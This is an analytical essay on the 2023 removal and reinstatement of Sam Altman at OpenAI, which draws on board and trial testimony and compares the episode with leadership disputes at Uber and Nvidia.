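Toner told the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had for years hindered the board's work by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at OpenAI and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board". *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation. After years of this, she said, all four directors who dismissed him had decided that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

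Her best-known example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. She repeated this under oath in 2026 and added that it had not surprised her, because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT was released, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released it without telling them. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness in his lawsuit, but her account agrees with Toner's.

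OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly as a "research preview", and few people expected it to become so popular, so a chief executive might reasonably have thought that the directors did not need to hear about it in advance. But the directors had a duty to make sure that OpenAI's technology benefited humanity, and they could not consider delaying a release they did not know about.

Toner also said in the podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, although he claimed to be an independent director. She said, too, that he had several times given the board false information about the company's safety processes. She is the main source for both charges. The charge about safety processes is more serious than the one about ChatGPT because it involves false statements rather than silence, but she gave no details that would let an outsider check it.

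Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" between him and the directors. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, in testimony quoted by Wang. If he was telling the truth, Toner was wrong to call him a liar. But he could have been sincere and still have left the board badly informed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over him but a low chance of knowing enough to use it, and Toner said that most of what it knew came from Altman. More independent sources of information might have kept the board better informed, and would have been a milder remedy than dismissal.

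Commentators guessed at the time that the directors had dismissed Altman over safety. Confino cited a New York Times report that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing products to market too fast, and The Economist also suspected that safety was involved. Toner denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. At the trial, Sutskever objected to how Altman treated his executives and called his behaviour "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. A former director who voted for the dismissal testified that Altman's deception had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). This evidence suggests that the directors worried about safety mainly because they did not trust Altman, who was in charge of it.

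### The dispute over Toner's seat

In October 2023 Toner and others published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner says Altman responded by lying to other directors "in order to try and push me off the board".

Sutskever confirmed part of this story, testifying that he had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and had at one point supported it. He thought that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. Altman therefore had a legitimate complaint, and Sutskever, who later voted to dismiss him, had shared it. However, Sutskever could not remember the specifics of their discussion. The allegation that Altman lied to get rid of Toner rests mainly on her word, and Altman testified that he was not trying to deceive the board.

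What Altman told the other directors would matter because removing Toner against her will would have taken four of the six votes, just as removing Altman did. If Brockman had backed him and Sutskever had continued to support removing her, Altman would still have needed the vote of either D'Angelo or McCauley. Toner's departure alone would not have protected Altman if Sutskever changed his mind, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would have held three of the five remaining seats. But if an ally of Altman's had then taken her seat, the board would have been split three to three, and his opponents could no longer have removed him.

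This charge is the most serious for anyone who wants a board to check a lab leader. Directors who are misled about a product can still dismiss the chief executive when they find out, but if he misleads them into removing a colleague, they may no longer have the votes. Toner may have been protecting her own seat, and the dispute over it probably made the four directors act sooner, but it is unlikely to have been their only reason. She said that the board was already talking "pretty seriously" about firing Altman when the dispute began, and Sutskever's doubts were older still.

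### 17 November

The four directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to defeat it. Sutskever had sent his memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner later said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers.

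Secrecy protected the vote but made the case against Altman harder to check. The directors could not easily interview a dozen managers about him without his hearing of it, and they could not ask investors or senior staff how they would react to his removal. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. At the trial he called the attempt a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate long throw at the end of a game.

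Altman seems not to have expected his dismissal. On Thursday 16 November he took part in a discussion at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders in San Francisco (O'Brien, 2023). Brockman described what happened next in a post on X. That night Sutskever texted Altman to arrange a call for noon on Friday. When Altman joined the video call, every director except Brockman was there. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would be out very soon.

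Brockman chaired the board but had not known about the meeting. About twenty minutes later Sutskever called him too, and told him he had lost his board seat but could keep his job. If the 48-hour rule still applied, nobody could properly have called a board meeting at such short notice and without telling Brockman. The dismissal could still have been valid, because the four directors could have used written consents to remove both men from the board and then to dismiss Altman.

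OpenAI (2023) said in its announcement that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's ability to do its job. The directors no longer had confidence in his leadership. Murati would become interim chief executive, and Brockman would be "stepping down" as chairman but staying at the company. This wording made Brockman's departure from the chair sound voluntary, but he resigned from OpenAI when he heard the news.

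The directors worded their statement carefully. They accused Altman of being less than candid, which a chief executive can be without lying, so they did not have to prove that he had meant to deceive them. But they gave no examples, so employees and investors could not tell whether he had hidden something dangerous or had merely been difficult to work with. Readers of the statement also had only the directors' word that the review had been thorough. Altman later called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and criticised how the board had handled it.

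Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had almost no warning. The Economist reported that he learned of the decision a few minutes before Altman did. Confino, citing Axios, reported that he learned one minute before the public announcement. Either way, the directors left no time to find out how Microsoft would respond, and they had not asked the staff. Sutskever testified that he had not expected OpenAI's employees "to feel strongly either way".

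## How was Altman's dismissal reversed in five days?

OpenAI's employees reacted strongly to the dismissal. The company held an all-hands meeting at 2 p.m. on Friday 17 November, two hours after Altman learned he had been fired. By that night, Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had followed Brockman in resigning. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign too.

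GeekWire found Scott's email among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, which also include text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives. Musk's lawyers selected these exhibits to support his case. The documents are better evidence of what Microsoft did that week than of what OpenAI's directors were thinking.

### Saturday and Sunday

The directors had told Murati on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive, which gave her less than a day to prepare. When she phoned Microsoft with the news, she sounded to Scott "like she had been run over by a truck". Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that within the next few days Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

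OpenAI's executives soon turned against the board. They told the directors that the company would not survive unless Altman came back, and that its collapse would go against the mission. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Toner replied that the collapse would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she had put it even more bluntly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

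Toner's remark enraged employees, but it followed from the directors' duty under the Charter to put humanity first. If the directors believed that OpenAI was dangerous under Altman, they could reasonably prefer that it not exist. Threatening the company's collapse also puts much less pressure on a board that would accept that outcome.

The executives proposed that the directors resign and hand over to "a qualified board", according to the staff letter quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The executives worked "around the clock" that weekend to reach a deal. Altman joined the talks, but by then he also had an option at Microsoft. Nadella had texted him on Saturday morning about "one idea". By 8:25 that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), which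 they could file when the state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company would "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman acknowledged the message.

The talks failed on Sunday. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. That night Sutskever told staff that Altman would definitely not return, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. A few hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team, and that colleagues would come with them.

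In her deposition, Toner blamed Murati for hesitating. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes her as saying that Murati held back to see "which way the wind would blow", without understanding that she herself "was the wind". Toner has an interest in sharing out the blame, but Murati was unusually well placed to defend the dismissal, because she was running the company and had supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo. However, she had never wanted Altman dismissed, and the directors had not asked whether she would defend their decision before they made her responsible for it.

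### Monday 20 November

The staff letter began to circulate on Monday. Its signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they might resign and join Microsoft's new subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They would do so "imminently" unless the directors appointed two new lead independent directors, reinstated Altman and Brockman, and all resigned. Their suggested directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board.

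The number of signatures rose throughout Monday. Tech Monitor reported 505 from a staff it put at 700, and Maginative later counted 737 out of 770. By the end of the day the total was 747 out of 770, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not independently confirm that every signature came from an employee, but a few false names would make little difference to so large a majority.

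Murati signed the letter demanding the board's resignation, as did Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Sutskever, who sat on the board and had told staff only the night before that Altman was not coming back. Sutskever announced that he "deeply regrets" his role, as reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it.

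Sutskever later told Musk's lawyer under oath that he had not been worried about losing his shares. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) puts his vested shares (those he already owned outright) at $4 billion. But he must have known about these shares when he voted to dismiss Altman on Friday. By Monday he had learned that his colleagues were ready to leave, and he had always opposed letting the company collapse. That explains his change of side at least as well as money does.

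After Sutskever defected, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority, with three of the four votes left on the board without Altman and Brockman. If the 2016 bylaws were still in force, they could even have removed Sutskever. But they now had to stay united, because if one of them had joined him, the board would have split two against two. Sutskever needed two of them to bring Altman back, and on Monday night none had given way.

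### What the staff could do

Several hundred simultaneous resignations could have left OpenAI unable to develop its models or serve its customers. Employees had to coordinate, because anyone who resigned alone would give up a well-paid job and make little difference to the board. The letter let each of them see how many others were prepared to leave. Signing it committed them to very little, because they wrote only that they "may choose to resign".

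Microsoft promised to hire all of OpenAI's employees and keep the team together, so they did not have to find separate jobs or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave en masse (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The offer also gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

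Nobody knows how many employees would have left. When it was over, Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee". Pachocki and the others who resigned on Friday had come back, and everyone else had only threatened to go. The threat worked because the directors could not assume it was a bluff. If only half of the staff had left, OpenAI would still have had 385 people, but the board could not have chosen who stayed, and Microsoft was probably keenest to hire the researchers OpenAI most needed.

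### Why 747 people signed

Employees first acted out of loyalty to Altman and Brockman, offering to follow them on Friday night, before there was a letter to sign or a job at Microsoft to go to. Pachocki was one of the people Sutskever had accused Altman of misleading, but if Pachocki felt misled, he still resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal. The evidence that a "whole horde" felt the same loyalty comes second-hand from Scott, whose company was helping Altman.

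Employees also had a financial reason to want him back. OpenAI was planning a tender offer, in which staff could sell some of their shares to investors, at a reported valuation of $86 billion. Buyers were unlikely to pay that price for a company whose leaders had gone and whose researchers might follow. Even employees who had never spoken to Altman could lose enough money for a house deposit, or in some cases a fortune, if he did not return.

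But money alone does not explain the threat to resign, because employees who leave normally give up their unvested shares. Microsoft could afford to make up that loss. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. That averages more than $32 million for each of 770 people, although a few very large holdings probably account for much of the total. The employees' letter mentioned only jobs, so it is unclear how many of them knew on Monday that Microsoft might match their shares.

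Peer pressure is harder to measure. The Guardian reported that many employees posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, said that everyone at the company was "united" and that this was "not a civil war". By Monday evening, anyone who had doubts about Altman was in a very small minority and would have to keep working with the majority whichever side won. About 240 people signed after the count reached 505. Some of them may have felt unable to refuse, but others may just have seen the letter later in the day.

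The directors also gave employees little reason to support the dismissal. Even Nadella could not get a clear explanation from them, according to Luciano-Adams. He suspected "jealousy" or a failure of communication. Employees had to guess too, and many knew Altman but hardly knew Toner or McCauley.

Better reasons would have helped the board, but perhaps not enough. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone else at OpenAI, and both signed the employees' letter. They feared that the company would collapse, and no evidence about Altman's honesty could remove that fear. More openness might have persuaded some of the others to wait for an investigation, which could have given the directors a few more days. Loyalty probably started the revolt, but money and the safety of being in a large majority better explain why nearly everyone joined.

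### What Microsoft and the other investors could do

In theory Microsoft could have switched off the computers that OpenAI depended on, but that would have put its own $13 billion investment at risk. Microsoft also sold products built on OpenAI's models, and according to Courthouse News, Nadella spent part of the crisis assuring customers that their services would continue. More plausibly, Microsoft could have put gradual pressure on OpenAI by limiting its access to new computing power. OpenAI would need far more of it to train its next models, and Microsoft had no obvious reason to be generous to a board that its chief executive considered "amateur city".

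Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's work. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, told the court that the companies' 2023 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property and let it place 20 of its engineers in OpenAI's operations. If most of the researchers had joined Microsoft, it could have continued much of OpenAI's work without OpenAI. The directors would still have controlled OpenAI, but they could no longer have stopped the people they were worried about.

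Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and testified that he was trying to stabilise OpenAI and help the board "get control of their own employees". He said in his deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse if they had gone to a competitor. He particularly wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or working for Google or Musk's xAI. Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, argued that Nadella was "instrumental" in bringing Altman back, Wang reported.

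Both accounts can be true. Nadella may have made the offer only to protect Microsoft, but it also strengthened Altman's position. By Monday, Microsoft was signalling that it would not oppose his return to OpenAI. Altman later thanked Microsoft's executives for being ready to take everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal", which suggests that he saw the new subsidiary mainly as a fallback.

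The jury did not settle how much influence Microsoft had in November 2023, because its decision was about deadlines. In May 2026 the jury found OpenAI, Altman and Brockman not liable and concluded that Musk had sued too late, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft. The judge then dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft.

The other investors had less power. They lobbied the directors and were still trying to bring Altman back on Monday, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Their strongest leverage was that they had not yet paid for the tender offer and could withdraw from it, which would hurt the employees and lead them to blame the board.

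Investors could also threaten to sue, although they would have had a difficult case because OpenAI had warned them in writing that its mission came before their profits. Even a weak lawsuit can frighten a part-time director, who may face years of legal bills and questions under oath. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Toner said after the crisis that a lawyer for the company had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. She did not give way at once, and the board held out for two more days after the weekend talks failed, so legal threats alone probably did not decide the outcome.

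### The board's choices on Monday

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have refused to reverse the dismissal. No employee or investor could outvote them, and Shear was already in office. They would have kept OpenAI's name, models and code. But only 23 employees had not signed the letter, and unless many of the other 747 were bluffing, the board would have had almost nobody left to work on the technology.

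Microsoft's offer greatly weakened Toner's argument that OpenAI's collapse could serve the mission. Before the offer, a collapse might have scattered the researchers and slowed the race to AGI. After it, most of them would probably have gone to Microsoft to do the same work under the same leader. Microsoft's directors had no duty to put humanity before shareholders. A board worried about Altman's honesty would have driven him out of a company it could supervise and into one where it had no say. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission.

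The directors had also considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors on Saturday or Sunday about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Given the timing, the proposal had probably been abandoned by the time the staff signed their letter. Sutskever did not know which side approached the other first, but the headline in The Information was *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*.

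Sutskever then joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. He recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify, and that the discussions lasted "extremely briefly". He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the most supportive. Marketing AI Institute reported that Sutskever had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, which she disputed on social media. In the deposition, he claimed only that she had told the board about the proposal and favoured it.

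Microsoft would have been one obstacle to a merger with Anthropic. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, investors in the for-profit company had to approve any merger, with votes weighted by how much each had invested. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money at that stage, so it had a veto. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had never rejected a request. But it would have had good reason to reject this one, since Anthropic had taken money from Amazon and Google, two of Microsoft's main competitors.

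Even with Microsoft's consent, a merger with Anthropic would not have solved the board's problem. It would have brought in a chief executive and a second team of researchers, but OpenAI's own employees could still have left. They were threatening to leave because they wanted Altman, and Amodei had himself left OpenAI less than three years earlier. The merger would also have concentrated power further by putting two of the leading AI companies under one man. The directors might have trusted him more than Altman, but they would have had even less chance of removing him if they changed their minds.

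That left reinstatement. The directors would have to admit defeat and most of them would lose their seats, but a nonprofit board would still control a working company. Altman could threaten to take the staff away, but the directors could bargain because only they had the legal right to appoint their successors. On Monday the three remaining directors still had all the formal authority they had needed on Friday, but they had lost the real authority to choose a chief executive, because the staff could refuse to work for their choice. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior defers to a subordinate because he knows too little to overrule him. OpenAI's directors thought they knew enough to overrule Altman and had done so, but they could not make others accept the decision.

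### Tuesday's deal

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman held no position at OpenAI and had no seat on its board, but he was proposing the people who would supervise him and asking Microsoft what it thought of them. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* identifies most of the candidates. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. The article's title comes from Scott's verdict on Greene. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board later.

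Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He was legally right. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones, and Shear was negotiating with the outgoing directors that day. But Altman asked Microsoft's executives if they could "live with" his final list, so he at least thought he needed their support. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and had wanted directors mature enough to make sure "OpenAI doesn't blow up".

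OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" on Tuesday night, when it was already Wednesday 22 November in Europe. It was still working out the details, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. Altman formally returned on 29 November. These were the terms, including those that OpenAI announced that day:

- Altman became chief executive again but did not recover his seat on the board, which he regained only in 2024.
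- Brockman returned to help run the company but also lost his board seat, and with it his position as chairman.
- Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.
- Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.
- Murati went back to being chief technology officer.
- Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, without a vote.
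- The new board promised to add more directors, improve OpenAI's governance and oversee an independent review of the crisis.

The employees had demanded that every director leave, but D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed. On a board of three, he needed only one more vote to dismiss him again. Taylor was one of the directors the staff had suggested, so Summers looked like the swing vote. Smith warned Altman that his "future would be decided by Larry", whom he called smart but "so mercurial". Altman thought the arrangement was "bullshit" but accepted it because he wanted to save the company. Microsoft also accepted it, despite Smith's objection, so its influence over the new board had limits.

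Altman also accepted an investigation into his own conduct by people he had not fully chosen. Altman and Taylor told staff and the public in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Taylor and Summers would form the committee overseeing it. D'Angelo was not on the committee, so no one who had voted on the dismissal would judge it. By 8 December the committee had hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the investigation.

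## Did the check fail, or did it correct a mistake?

Altman and two of the directors who dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, agree that the board's power to fire him did not work, but they disagree about whether it should have. Altman thinks the directors made a bad decision that others were right to undo. Toner and McCauley stand by the decision and blame financial pressure for its reversal. A third explanation is that OpenAI's structure would have prevented any board from removing a popular chief executive.

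### Why both sides call it a failure

Altman told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that the board's power to fire him "didn't quite work" in practice, and he called this "its own kind of governance failure". He had at first accepted the dismissal as the will of the board, although he thought it was a really bad decision. He fought it only later, and he was confident he could defend what he had done.

The admission undercut his earlier assurance to the public, so he had little to gain from it. He also separated the question of whether the directors were right about him from whether they could make their decision last. Even if they were wrong about him, he was a poor judge of that. Most dismissed chief executives probably think they deserve to stay, and one who obeys the board only when he agrees with it is not under its control.

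Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had joined OpenAI's board hoping its structure could be a model for other AI companies. Experience had persuaded them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They said Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols, and that the board had dismissed him to rescue the structure. Since no company had seemed better placed than OpenAI to govern itself, they concluded that governments had to regulate the industry.

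Toner and McCauley's explanation fits much of what happened. Employees were about to sell shares, investors threatened to sue, and Microsoft was ready to spend billions of dollars to hire the staff. But several researchers resigned on the first night, before anyone had offered them anything, and a laboratory with no investors could still lose people loyal to its head. Toner and McCauley also have a reason to prefer this explanation, because their own mistakes mattered less if any board would have failed against profit incentives.

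In a Decoder interview in November 2026, Toner said that she would do it again. There is a case for acting even if the directors had expected to lose. Until they tried to use their power, the public and OpenAI's staff could believe that somebody was able to stop Altman. The attempt showed that this belief was wrong, so people could look for a stronger check. But three of the four directors who had been willing to use the power lost their seats, which made a second attempt less likely.

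The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, Adam D'Angelo kept his, and Altman had to accept an investigation. This would have been a success if the four directors had wanted only to loosen Altman's hold on the board, but they had set out to remove him, and he regained his board seat as soon as the investigation ended.

### What WilmerHale found

WilmerHale spent about three months investigating the dismissal for the new directors Taylor and Summers. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews with the former directors, their advisers, OpenAI's executives and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the results on 8 March 2024.

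WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not from concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It found that the directors had expected Altman's removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. It also found that they had hurried, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

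WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's board announced its full confidence in Altman and Brockman the same day.

WilmerHale's conclusion supports Altman less than that announcement suggests. Very little that a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss him. If directors no longer believe what he tells them, they can lawfully dismiss him even if he has broken no rule, and they may be wise to do so. The dispute is over whether the directors used their discretion well, and WilmerHale's published conclusions do not settle that.

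The criticisms of the process are more damaging to the old board. Sutskever later admitted under oath that the process was rushed and that he had passed along claims he had not checked. The directors feared that Altman would defeat an open inquiry, but they could have used their four votes to suspend him first and then hired investigators. Employees would have had less reason to revolt against a temporary decision, and the directors would have had evidence to show them when the investigation ended.

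The finding about safety seems to contradict what Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist. The two accounts are compatible if the directors did not object to any particular product but thought they could not supervise safety under a chief executive they did not believe. Taylor and Summers took the finding further in their reply in The Economist, writing that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They also wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. That is weak evidence about how he had treated the previous board, because losing his job over questions about his candour gave him a strong reason to be candid with the next one.

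OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full findings, the interviews or the documents. In its summary, OpenAI did not say whether Altman had been less than candid with the directors, the only reason they had given for dismissing him. It also did not address the start-up fund, the attempt to remove Toner or the dispute over safety reviews. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had given few details to justify its conclusion.

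The lack of detail matters more because Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. They had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding against him could have restarted the crisis they had been appointed to end. They may still have judged the evidence fairly, but outsiders had to take their word for it, much as employees had to take the old board's word in November. Much of the detail came out only in 2026, when witnesses testified in Musk's lawsuit. Their testimony damaged both Altman's reputation for honesty and the directors' reputation for care.

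### Were the staff a legitimate check?

The case for reversing Altman's dismissal can be made without clearing him. Nobody outside the board could vote OpenAI's directors out, so if they made a serious mistake, only the people they relied on could correct it. The 747 employees who signed the letter included many who worked with Altman far more closely than Toner or McCauley did. They threatened to resign, which any worker may do. A board whose mission is to build AGI safely also needs people to build it, and these directors could not persuade even their own interim chief executive.

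This argument is stronger because the directors gave no examples of Altman's lack of candour. They may have wanted to protect Murati and other witnesses, and may have feared a lawsuit. But they were asking employees to accept on trust a decision that could destroy the company and the employees' savings, and employees could reasonably refuse.

But the staff held shares that would lose much of their value if Altman stayed away, and no one could have held 747 employees to account if their choice harmed the mission. Directors, by contrast, breach a legal duty if they put their own profit first, and a state attorney general can take them to court for it. Staff support also protects a leader for being popular, so a chief executive who misled the board but paid his staff well and treated them kindly could expect the same rescue as an honest one.

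Owning shares doesn't disqualify people from judging a chief executive. Shareholders choose the directors at most companies, and few people think that is illegitimate. The employees' financial stake matters more at OpenAI because its founders had put a nonprofit in charge so that people with such a stake would not have final control. The revolt was strong evidence that the employees had no confidence in the directors. But they also had not seen Sutskever's memo or Murati's screenshots, so it did little to show whether Altman had misled the board.

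### Did the structure doom the directors?

On the structural explanation, the directors' skill hardly mattered. They answered only to themselves, and everything they controlled could leave.

The first part of this is right, and it hurt the directors as well as the public. The directors had elected one another, so when the staff called them incapable, they could not reply that shareholders, a trust or a public body had chosen them and still supported them. A board with that kind of support can hold out for longer.

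The second part is an exaggeration, since the directors would have kept OpenAI's name, code and models even if the whole staff had left. But those would not have been enough to run a leading AI company.

Different choices might also have changed the result under the same rules. The directors could have asked Murati whether she would defend the dismissal before they appointed her. They could have given the staff two or three well-documented examples. If Sutskever had not changed sides, the staff letter would have lacked its most respected scientist. These alternatives can't be tested directly, so the best available test is to look at companies with other structures that tried to remove a founder.

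### Uber in 2017

Travis Kalanick co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber and ran it until June 2017. That February, Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment there. Uber hired outside lawyers to investigate its culture, and Kalanick went on indefinite leave. On 20 June five large investors sent him a letter demanding that he resign at once, and he did so within hours. The New York Times, which obtained the letter, reported that the five held more than a quarter of Uber's stock and about 40% of the votes.

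Kalanick also had supporters among the staff. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition asking the board to bring him back in some operating role. That was less than a tenth of the workforce, compared with 97% at OpenAI. He kept his seat on the board, and there was talk that summer of a comeback. In August the venture capital firm Benchmark, one of the five investors, sued him, alleging that he had fraudulently obtained the right to fill three additional board seats. He denied it. Later that month Uber chose Dara Khosrowshahi as chief executive, and in October the board voted to end super-voting shares. Kalanick never got his job back, and he left the board at the end of 2019.

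Unlike OpenAI's directors, Uber's investors had votes of their own, could refuse to put more money into the company, and could pay for a long court fight. But the case against Kalanick had also been public for four months, so nobody at Uber had to guess why he was leaving. Uber also depended less than OpenAI on a few hundred researchers, and no other company was offering to hire its whole staff, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's. Uber's experience is therefore consistent with the structural explanation, but equally consistent with the view that OpenAI's directors failed because they acted suddenly and explained nothing.

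### Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia, which Jensen Huang co-founded and runs, designs most of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, of passing them to China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing.

Huang was easier to remove than most tech founders. According to IBTimes Australia's *Why Did Jensen Huang Resign So Fast?*, a majority of Nvidia's 11 directors could dismiss him with or without cause. He owned about 3.5% of the company and had no super-voting shares.

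Officially, Huang resigned. Nvidia announced on 12 November that he had stepped down as president, chief executive and director. The board had accepted his resignation the night before, according to the stock-exchange filing described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. IBTimes Australia found no mention of a disagreement with the board in the filing. On 3 December, Huang told a Senate committee under oath that he had left voluntarily.

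The timing suggests that he had little choice. On Sunday 8 November the board expressed confidence in him. On Wednesday the New York Times reported a second affair, with an Nvidia vice president who reported to him directly. Within hours the Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to oust him, and he left that night. Raw Story's *Insiders sharply undercut MAGA-friendly CEO's blockbuster testimony* (2026) cites a Semafor report that at least one director had urged him to resign before a key board meeting. Both accounts could be true, since he may have chosen to resign because he expected the board to dismiss him otherwise. But because he resigned, Nvidia's directors never formally voted to remove him.

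The directors did rule out Jensen Huang's return. On 17 November the chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026). Huang had posted on X a few hours earlier that he would be honoured to come back. On 22 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him.

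#### Who wanted him back

Some employees campaigned for Huang, but a much smaller share of the workforce than at OpenAI. A senior employee, Nader Khalil, wrote to the directors and Huang's roughly 60 direct reports that "irreplaceable talent" was thinking of leaving, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter*. A separate open letter attracted more than 188,000 signatures, including Kalanick's, mostly from outsiders, although some of the people listed said they had never signed. The campaign's own website counted 8,583 current employees among the signatories, just over 20% of the workforce, according to Financial Express' *'Bring Jensen back'*. The signatories asked the board to bring Huang back during an independent investigation and to explain itself publicly and promptly.

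Leading technology founders were more vocal. Musk warned that Nvidia would lose important deals without Huang. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Paul Graham, Altman's old mentor, as writing that everyone in technology thought the board had made "a huge mistake", except the board itself, whose members were "not in tech".

Two Nvidia shareholders, the investment firms Altimeter and Atreides, were more cautious. In a letter reported in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Shareholders Push For Slow, Measured CEO Search* (2026), they asked the directors to take their time and leave open the possibility of Huang's return. They wrote that the board had the right to decide against him once it knew all the facts.

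The fall in Nvidia's share price put much more pressure on the board than any of these letters. The shares fell by roughly 30% after Huang resigned. Investors were already worried about spending on AI and about the midterm elections, so his departure doesn't explain the whole fall. Their response to his return is clearer evidence of what they thought he was worth. By the middle of 23 November, when the company announced his reinstatement, the shares had risen about 34%, to roughly 94% of their price before he left.

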